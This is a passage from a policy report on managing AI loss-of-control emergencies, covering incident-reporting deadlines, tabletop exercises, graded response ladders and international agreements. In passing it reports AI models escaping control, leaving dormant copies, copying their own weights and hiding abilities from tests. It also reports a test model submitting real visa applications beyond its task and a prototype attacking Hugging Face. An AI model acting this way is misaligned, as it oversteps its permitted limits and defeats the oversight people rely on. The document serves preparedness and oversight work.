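In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that officials must both contain an AI system and neutralise it before they relax any restrictions. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions end. Nobody can prove that no copy exists, so the plan has to name someone to decide when to stop searching.

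Gruetzemacher also proposes preparing society for the response itself. Officials will be more willing to shut down networks or power supplies if they know that food and medicine will still reach people. These preparations would also help in other emergencies, so they are easier to justify than measures that only help against a rogue AI system.

### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these deadlines.

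| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

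The EU Code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't follow it must show compliance another way.

The American deadlines might not apply to the Friday escape. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's text is nearly identical, according to Zhang and colleagues. The EU Code is stricter here because it treats a model's copying of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company would have to report within five days.

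No federal law sets a general deadline for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents at about the same time. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

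An incident made public that autumn shows how long disclosure can take. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The public heard about it in October, five months after the first applications.

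Faster reports would help, but someone must still be able to act on them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that reporting laws are based on the assumption that whoever receives a report can find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. California's reports on critical safety incidents go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has far more experience of wildfires and earthquakes than of AI. A company could report on time to an office where nobody can interpret a model's logs or knows which cloud provider to call.

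### American and Chinese preparations

Some of these gaps were already clear in 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined US federal readiness in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new AI system to speed up its own research tenfold. Tests suggest the system may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's network. The system behaves helpfully, but the evaluators doubt they could tell if it was lying. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

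Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including that the government regularly interview developers' employees, staff a hotline with people who understand AI emergencies, and place auditors inside companies, as it does at nuclear plants. They also recommended that it set up an AI emergency unit, write and rehearse plans for particular scenarios, and make clear which agency is responsible for what. Two years later, there has been partial progress on a few of these. For example, OpenAI is bringing in embedded assessors, but they come from private organisations and report on one company. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better incident response, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described it as a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had the authority to act.

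China started from a general emergency system it has been building since the early 2000s. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, like earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines use the four phases of China's emergency law, and Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each phase.

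| Phase | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds; a dedicated channel between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; cloud providers watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspend public and internal access to a dangerous model; report the incident |
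| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

The first two phases get most of the attention. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it offers less to an official already facing an emergency. They also note that existing Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

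China has had one small test. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code anyone can download, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Restricting what public bodies can install is much easier than finding a model that has escaped.

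### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

A detailed plan can fail because it was written for a different crisis. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should instead use capability-based planning, as defence planners already do, and work out what they must be able to do across many possible crises. The influenza plans were more useful than Mengesha and colleagues suggest, however, because they also supplied the draft of the Coronavirus Act.

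British planning is also a poor fit for AI. The government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a long-term trend rather than a possible source of sudden emergencies.

In their pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues considered four dangers and chose three yes-or-no questions for each: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For loss of control, they asked whether the AI system was concentrated in a few places, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so each danger should get eight scenarios, even if some seem unlikely. Including every combination guards against favouring whichever threat is in the news. The US government once used fifteen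 scenarios for emergency planning, and twelve of them were about terrorism.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. For every scenario, a rater decides:

- whether the capability would be of any use;
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time;
- whether the response would fail without it;
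- how effective it would be, on a three-point scale;
- how much harm it would do to others, on a three-point scale.

Pairing the 65 capabilities with the 28 scenarios in the final set gives 1,820 combinations. The team had time to rate 13 of the capabilities.

All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of those 12 might do little better than one with none. Even if a government had all 12, and each worked 90 percent of the time independently of the others, they would all work at once only 28 percent of the time.

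The pilot also compared several strategies a government might follow, such as choosing measures that help in many situations or ones that protect against the worst cases. Getting government bodies to work together ranked at or near the top under most of these strategies, but it changed the course of the crisis, with an acceptable burden on others, in only one of the 28 scenarios (about 4 percent). Containing a model where people were using it did so in nine (32 percent), the highest share of any capability.

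Mengesha and colleagues treat these numbers as tentative, writing that they "do not (strongly) hold the preliminary results". The researchers did the ratings themselves, and none of them rated any capability more than twice. They also acknowledge that another team would have chosen different scenarios, and that nobody knows how well a government can do something it has never tried. The method identifies what to prepare but not when to use it, so a government would still need a trigger.

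Because coordination did well under most strategies, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments immediately name a lead body for each type of crisis and check whether they have working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. Both steps are cheap, and they would fill the midnight row and part of the 6 a.m. row in the example.

### What happened in the exercises

Several governments and research organisations have rehearsed AI emergencies in tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an invented crisis.

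| Exercise | Players | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity agency CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | 4 hours | Cyber incident involving an AI system |
| RAND, from spring 2025 | 50 people in four groups | 2 hours per group | Rogue AI agents |
| US Army, April 2026 | 14 technology executives, with Army leaders | Half a day | Using AI for cyber defence |
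| NATO in Poland, reported June 2026 | Not stated | 3 days | Cyberattacks combined with AI-generated disinformation |
| RAND Europe, reported July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Two rounds | Criminal misuse of an AI model |

The government exercises reveal little about loss of control. CISA practised sharing information with companies and has since run a second exercise, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the incident it simulated in 2024. The NATO exercise, described in FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), was about people using AI as a weapon. The closest match to the Friday escape is a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology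 (IST), an American think tank. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, players acting as US agencies received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and then signs of foreign interference.

The fullest published account of an exercise is RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players who suspected China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. But if a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they wanted to know who was responsible before choosing. Meanwhile, they could agree on steps that made sense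 either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They wanted to shut down vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the four groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

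These results are limited because 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only one group consisted entirely of current and former officials. The exercise also skipped the week between the two rounds, when a contingency plan would matter most, and didn't test whether a cloud provider would respond in the middle of the night.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND Europe's exercises with serving officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who were using an AI model for cyberattacks. Their government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on what the developer told them. In the second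 round, a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the officials lost most of their leverage.

They found specific advice for the people most at risk more useful than broad public warnings or silence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are making their own plans for the day after a major incident, including for a public revolt.

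The European officials also wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without such thresholds, the officials had spent part of the exercise debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

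## How should a response be graded when the warning is unclear?

Officials in RAND Europe's exercises wanted an agreed crisis threshold. This would help, but a government with no responses prepared below that threshold must either ignore a warning or treat it as an emergency. Most AI warnings are too ambiguous for either option. For example, a disputed test result is a poor reason to cut off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, but the government should still respond to it.

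If a full stop is the only measure ready, officials will tend to wait until they are nearly certain, or act on weak evidence that they then have to defend as strong. The Fable 5 order shut out every user over a jailbreak that Anthropic blocked with a new classifier less than three weeks later. Milder measures need less evidence. Under the expected-loss rule, a measure that costs a tenth as much is worth taking at a tenth of the probability, if it prevents as much harm.

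### Rules for a response ladder

A response ladder is a set of measures ordered from mild to severe, with rules for moving up and down. Each step should depend on evidence that officials can check. Cheap, reversible measures come first because early evidence is usually weak and officials will often be wrong. Officials should still be able to skip steps if strong evidence arrives all at once.

Every step needs a time limit and its own rule for stepping down. The threshold for stepping down needs to be lower than the one for stepping up, because otherwise chance variation in test results can keep switching the measure on and off.

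Suppose an institute tests a model every month, with ten attempts each time, and restricts it whenever at least five succeed. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent, it will reach five in 62 percent of the tests. The restriction will start or end about every two months, although the model hasn't changed. If the institute instead lifts the restriction only after a test with two or fewer successes, the restriction will start or end only about every ten months. However, a model that has become safer may stay restricted for longer.

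### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Two international bodies share the work of responding to dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out a series of thresholds and the action recommended at each.

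| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start emergency planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 percent threshold as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late.

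A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers first put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at about 0.05 percent. The estimate passed 1 percent a month later, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first formal warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which gave the chance as 1.3 percent. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell below 1 percent within three days. IAWN kept checking before it gave the all-clear on 24 February, when the chance was down to 0.004 percent, according to its *Final Notification* (2025).

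Specialists had expected the estimate to rise. Astronomers calculate a range of places where the asteroid could be on the date of the possible impact, and each observation narrows that range. If Earth takes up 1 unit of a range 100 units wide, and every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If the range shrinks to 33 units and still includes Earth, the chance rises to 3 percent. A further observation may then exclude Earth. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), a NASA specialist suggested in January that the figure could reach 4 or 5 percent before, hopefully, falling to zero.

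The network therefore decided in advance which changes would prompt another notice. IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025) records that the network would issue one only if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April. Officials did not have to respond to each new estimate in between.

The asteroid also met the threshold for planning space missions, because its estimated size was 40 to 90 metres. SMPAG decided on 31 January it was too early to act and set a deadline of late April or early May for reconsidering. The thresholds were only guidance, and Borzych reports that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting. That was probably right, though there was less time to spare than it seemed. Analysts later found that a mission to inspect the asteroid could in theory have launched in December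 2025, but nobody could yet prepare one that quickly.

Some astronomers who study the size and composition of asteroids heard about 2024 YR4 too late to observe it at its closest, so an earlier, milder alert would have helped. NASA and its partners have since tried alerting specialists when an asteroid reaches the lowest danger level, which happens two or three times a year.

The ladder also gave no guidance on a danger outside its scope. By June 2025, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3 percent, but the network had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts. That chance fell to zero in March 2026, according to IAWN.

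AI officials can copy the practice of setting rules for notices in advance more easily than they can copy the percentages. Three centres separately calculated the asteroid's chance of impact, and at the peak their answers ranged only from 2.3 to 3.1 percent. No comparable calculation exists for the chance of an AI system escaping its developer's control.

### Pandemic phases and the 2009 review

The World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale for influenza in 2009. Phase 4 meant a new virus was causing sustained outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant this was happening in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant it was happening in a second region too. When a new swine flu virus appeared that spring, WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June.

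WHO's pandemic phases measured the virus's spread but not its severity, and most patients recovered without treatment. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so they were committed to large purchases because of how far the virus had spread. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. An independent committee found no evidence of this in 2011, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and said WHO should have measured severity better.

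But severity is hard to measure during an outbreak. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments. An AI ladder could repeat the original mistake if its steps were based on how many models show a behaviour and not on how much harm the behaviour could do.

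### Stock-market circuit breakers

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. Today, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it again, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and none of those falls reached 13 percent.

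China tried a similar system in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes at 5 percent and closed the market at 7 percent. Prices reached both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system on the evening of the second closure.

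Economists call one likely cause the magnet effect. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a 2024 theoretical model that circuit breakers can increase volatility this way as prices approach the limit. The real-world evidence is mixed. Chinese investors also had economic reasons to sell, and American exchanges and other market participants found little sign of the effect in their review of March 2020.

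China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so frightened investors had little chance to calm down. An AI developer that expects a restriction next week might also react early, by releasing its model this week or by publishing the weights so that no restriction can work. The early steps of an AI ladder should therefore require developers to postpone such releases.

Thresholds can also become outdated. On 27 October 1997, American exchanges halted trading after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. Share prices had risen so much that the fall was less than 5 percent. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the following year.

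### Colour-coded terror alerts

The US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism in March 2002, running from green to red. The scale had no published measurable thresholds, and officials chose the colour by judgement. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, usually telling the public little about the threat or what to do. They raised the level for air travel in August 2006, and it was still orange when the government abandoned the scale in April 2011.

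The replacement had two levels, "elevated" and "imminent", and every alert had to describe the threat and include an expiry date. These changes fixed the old system's most obvious faults but made officials reluctant to issue alerts, and they issued none in more than four years. Without the lower levels, the system had nothing suitable for an unclear warning, and in December 2015 the government added a milder notice, called a bulletin, for general trends.

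### Proposals for AI

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a colour-coded scale from 0 to 5 for IST. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place because it began in a controlled test, as at Level 1, but was also an isolated real incident, as at Level 2, and did measurable harm, which is one of the signs of Level 4. The scale also does not list actions for each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use.

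O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, start from the measures instead. They describe five kinds:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or filtering some of its abilities;
- forbidding some uses;
- shutting it down.

A developer can combine these. In one scenario, a company limits the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

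Governments also have to decide what evidence should move the response up a level. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account, the jailbreak behind the June order would score low on added ability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks more broadly, by urgency and possible consequences, and distinguishes situations that need a rapid response from those that need long-term monitoring.

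Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. One of the measures multiplies the computation used to train a model by two numbers between 0 and 1, for its autonomy and its reach:

risk score = computation × autonomy × reach

If a model's reach rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because it gains users and connections to other systems, its score doubles and its developer must apply stronger safeguards. A model in an isolated test would score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models. The attack on Hugging Face supports having a minimum, because the models' reach changed as soon as they got out. These scores would set the normal level of safeguards, and a dangerous test result could raise it immediately. Nobody has tried the system yet, and the scores are rough estimates.

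Graded responses can be automatic or deliberate. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. These accidents usually stop once someone disconnects the systems. If an AI system actively resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, with each harsher measure needing approval from a higher-ranking official. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electricity, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

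### A worked ladder for one model

The following ladder extends the test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. The institute runs the test with the model's safeguards off to learn what the model can do, and with them on to learn what a determined user could make it do. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence | Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report and retest | Three break-ins in 10 attempts, or an event that undermines the developer's safety case | The institute makes 100 further attempts in each condition | Institute's duty officer |
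| 2. Hold | 30 break-ins in 100, safeguards off | The developer keeps detailed logs and postpones wider access or publication of the weights | Institute's director |
| 3. Restrict functions | 50 in 100, safeguards off | Hacking requests go to a weaker model | Institute's director |
| 4. Limit access | 10 in 100, safeguards on | Only vetted security teams can use the model | Institute's director, who informs the minister |
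| 5. Suspend service | Attackers are using the model and step 4 has not stopped them | No one outside the company can use it | Minister |
| 6. Suspend all use | The model has acted outside its permitted environment and may do so again | The company stops internal use too, and preserves the weights and logs | Minister, or the duty officer for the first 24 hours |

The second trigger for step 1 comes from *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). It proposes that developers write a national security case for a system before release and tell the government within 24 hours about events that weaken any of the case's claims.

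| Step | Starts within | Time limit | How officials undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 14 days | The retest ends | Testers' time and computing power |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30 days | The developer resumes its plans | Delayed products, more stored user data |
| 3 | 48 hours | 60 days | The developer restores the functions | Some legitimate security work stops |
| 4 | 48 hours | 60 days | Users return in groups | Lost sales, and customers must switch models |
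| 5 | 4 hours | 7 days, unless a judge extends it | Vetted users return first | Customers and defenders lose the service |
| 6 | 1 hour | A judge reviews it every 7 days | The model restarts in isolation | Research stops, and so does any service that uses the model |

Officials can skip steps when raising the response but must lower it one step at a time. For the response to drop from step 3, for example, the model would need to succeed in fewer than 40 of 100 attempts in each of two separate tests. The response also drops one step when an order reaches its time limit without new evidence. Step 6 is an exception, because letting an order lapse could release a model that nobody has contained. A developer that has improved its safeguards can request a retest, and if the institute doesn't complete it within a week, the response drops one step so that slow testing doesn't prolong a temporary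 measure.

This ladder corrects the flaw in the model clause, which would have kept a capable model from the public no matter how good its safeguards were. Fable 5 would probably have started at step 3. Anthropic was already blocking hacking requests, and it now sends blocked requests to an older model. Amazon's report would have prompted a retest, and officials would have limited access only if testers had broken in at least ten times with the safeguards on. The risk is that attackers could have used a serious jailbreak during the retest. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face would have gone straight to step 6 if OpenAI had reported it in time.

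A government could use a similar ladder for its own use of AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends automatic triggers for stricter access, independent review or suspension. It also recommends sorting uses partly by whether officials can reverse a mistake; a wrong tax bill, for example, is easier to correct than a wrongful arrest.

### Do false alarms wear out trust?

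A ladder with low early thresholds will produce many false alarms, and people may stop listening, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In experiments Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people threatened with an electric shock that never came reacted with less fear to the next threat.

Evidence from real emergencies is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more tornado deaths. But surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, published in 2019, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter, and that residents had little idea what the rate was. A 1998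 study of two hurricanes in the Carolinas found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on decisions to evacuate.

How officials describe the risk may matter more than a small change in the false-alarm rate. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt roads on cold nights. They followed advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

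These studies support giving a probability, where one exists, and explaining beforehand how it might change. They are less informative about AI, where most early warnings would go to a few officials and companies. Someone who receives twenty mistaken alerts a year may react differently from a resident who hears one tornado siren. Limiting step 1 to specialists would at least keep false alarms from reducing public trust. Astronomers may soon learn more about repeated false alarms, because two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones.

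### Fast threats, slow drift and published weights

A government that escalates its response one step at a time could act too late against a fast threat. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Being able to skip steps helps only if someone notices the threat in time, so the first response to a possible escape should be automatic. Developers could build systems that disconnect a model when monitoring detects a breach or stops working. A model that recognises tests could still hide its abilities and stay below every threshold, so officials should also accept other evidence, such as logs from real use, as grounds for escalating.

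A ladder can also make it easier to tolerate growing danger. Zhang and colleagues report that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, METR's policy director worried that moving away from "binary thresholds" could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk grows gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The same could happen if a government keeps renewing step 3 while models become more capable, so some thresholds should stay firm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework combines both approaches, with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and oversight, and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release.

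Some decisions cannot be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public, and the same is true of steps 3 to 6 in the worked ladder. Step 2 therefore postpones publication on fairly weak evidence. Officials can also make irreversible mistakes. The shutdown options O'Brien and colleagues list include destroying a model and its data, which would also destroy evidence of what went wrong.

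## Can countries agree on a response before the crisis?

Suspending an AI model in one country doesn't stop copies or equally capable models abroad, so other governments, including rivals, may have to act too. Countries have prepared joint responses to epidemics, nuclear accidents and chemical weapons. Rivals have generally found it easier to agree to share information than to agree to limit what they build. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not said publicly what would happen after an alert.

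### Forms of advance agreement

| Form | Example | What starts it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | WHO's International Health Regulations | An outbreak that may threaten other countries | A report within 24 hours of assessing it |
| Hotline | Washington–Moscow link, 1963 | Either side sends a message | Nothing compulsory |
| Shared red line | Chemical Weapons Convention | A member makes or uses a chemical weapon | Inspections and possible penalties |
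| Draft treaty kept ready | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Countries become willing to adopt it | Final negotiation and ratification |
| Sanctions that return automatically | "Snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran | A complaint by a party to the deal | Sanctions resume after 30 days |

A red line, an act that every party agrees to forbid, needs an agreed consequence for breaches as well as a way to detect them. Inspectors found that Syria's air force used chemical weapons in March 2017, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021.

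The Kigali Amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed such an amendment in 2009, and governments adopted one seven years later without an emergency to prompt them. Chatham House cites it as a success for prepared texts, because an American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. The case shows that governments can adopt an existing draft once politics change, but not that having a draft speeds up the response to a crisis.

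### WHO's reporting deadlines

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

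If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, and a government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found an online notice from Wuhan's health authorities about unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January, about a day late. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence more than a week before any of them published it. WHO could not penalise either delay. It declared an international emergency on 30 January, yet most governments did little for weeks, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. Faster notification would have helped, but governments probably lost more time by responding slowly to the warning.

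Prompt reporting can hurt the country that does it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, although WHO advised against them.

An AI agreement could use the same method. Officials might ask whether a model had acted outside its permitted environment, reached computers in another country, evaded a shutdown, or shown a fault that other developers' models might share. If at least two answers were yes, the government would have to report the incident. The attack on Hugging Face would have met the first condition and perhaps the second, since the site has users all over the world. Governments can only report incidents they know about, so the agreement would also need national laws requiring developers to report quickly.

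### The snapback on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions. Restoring them would normally have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions would instead return 30 days after a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

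| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany report Iran's non-compliance |
| 19 September | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted gets four of the nine votes it needs |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also gets four |
| 27 September, evening in New York | The sanctions return |
| 18 October | The snapback power would have expired |

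Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They argued that the European countries had broken their own commitments and had not followed the deal's procedure for disputes. The mechanism formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

The United States had tried to start the snapback process earlier, in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Most of the Security Council thought it no longer had the right to do so, and the Council took no action. An AI agreement with a snapback would therefore have to state who may start the process, and whether a country that has left or broken the agreement keeps that right.

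Suppose the agreement let a country buy advanced chips as long as it admitted inspectors. A complaint could restore export restrictions after 30 days unless a panel voted to keep trade open. Delay would then hurt a country that blocked inspections. Thirty days is fairly long, though, since models' time horizons grow by about 21 percent in that period at METR's latest doubling time.

### Treaties proposed for AI

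Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can adopt when a crisis makes them willing. States would settle the scope, main obligations, wording and general compliance arrangements in advance. Each agreement would be divided into modules so that governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. It would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. Crossing a red line could activate a particular protocol. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, a protocol for reporting threats could take effect.

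The plan postpones decisions on enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. This makes the treaty easier to draft but leaves some of the hardest bargaining for the crisis. Ratification could then take years unless states applied the treaty provisionally.

Countries can make some preparations without a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. The UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents, and allied countries' AI safety institutes could form joint rapid-response teams. Diplomats could also set up private back-channels to explore a compromise without public pressure.

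Scientists have already suggested some red lines. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by 5 December.

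Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025, which countries would join before the danger was clear. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would be audited, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. As with Karnofsky's tripwire, a government that doubts AI will become dangerous could still sign. The laboratory experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that the treaty would have to define "unacceptable" precisely. Both rivals would also have to accept the auditors, and China was not a founding member of the existing network of institutes.

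The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a stricter draft in November 2025. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, and its goal would be to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

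| Proposal | Trigger | Obligations | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House's prepared treaty | A crisis or a crossed red line | Whatever the chosen modules require, such as reporting threats | Safety institutes, joint investigations and outside monitoring |
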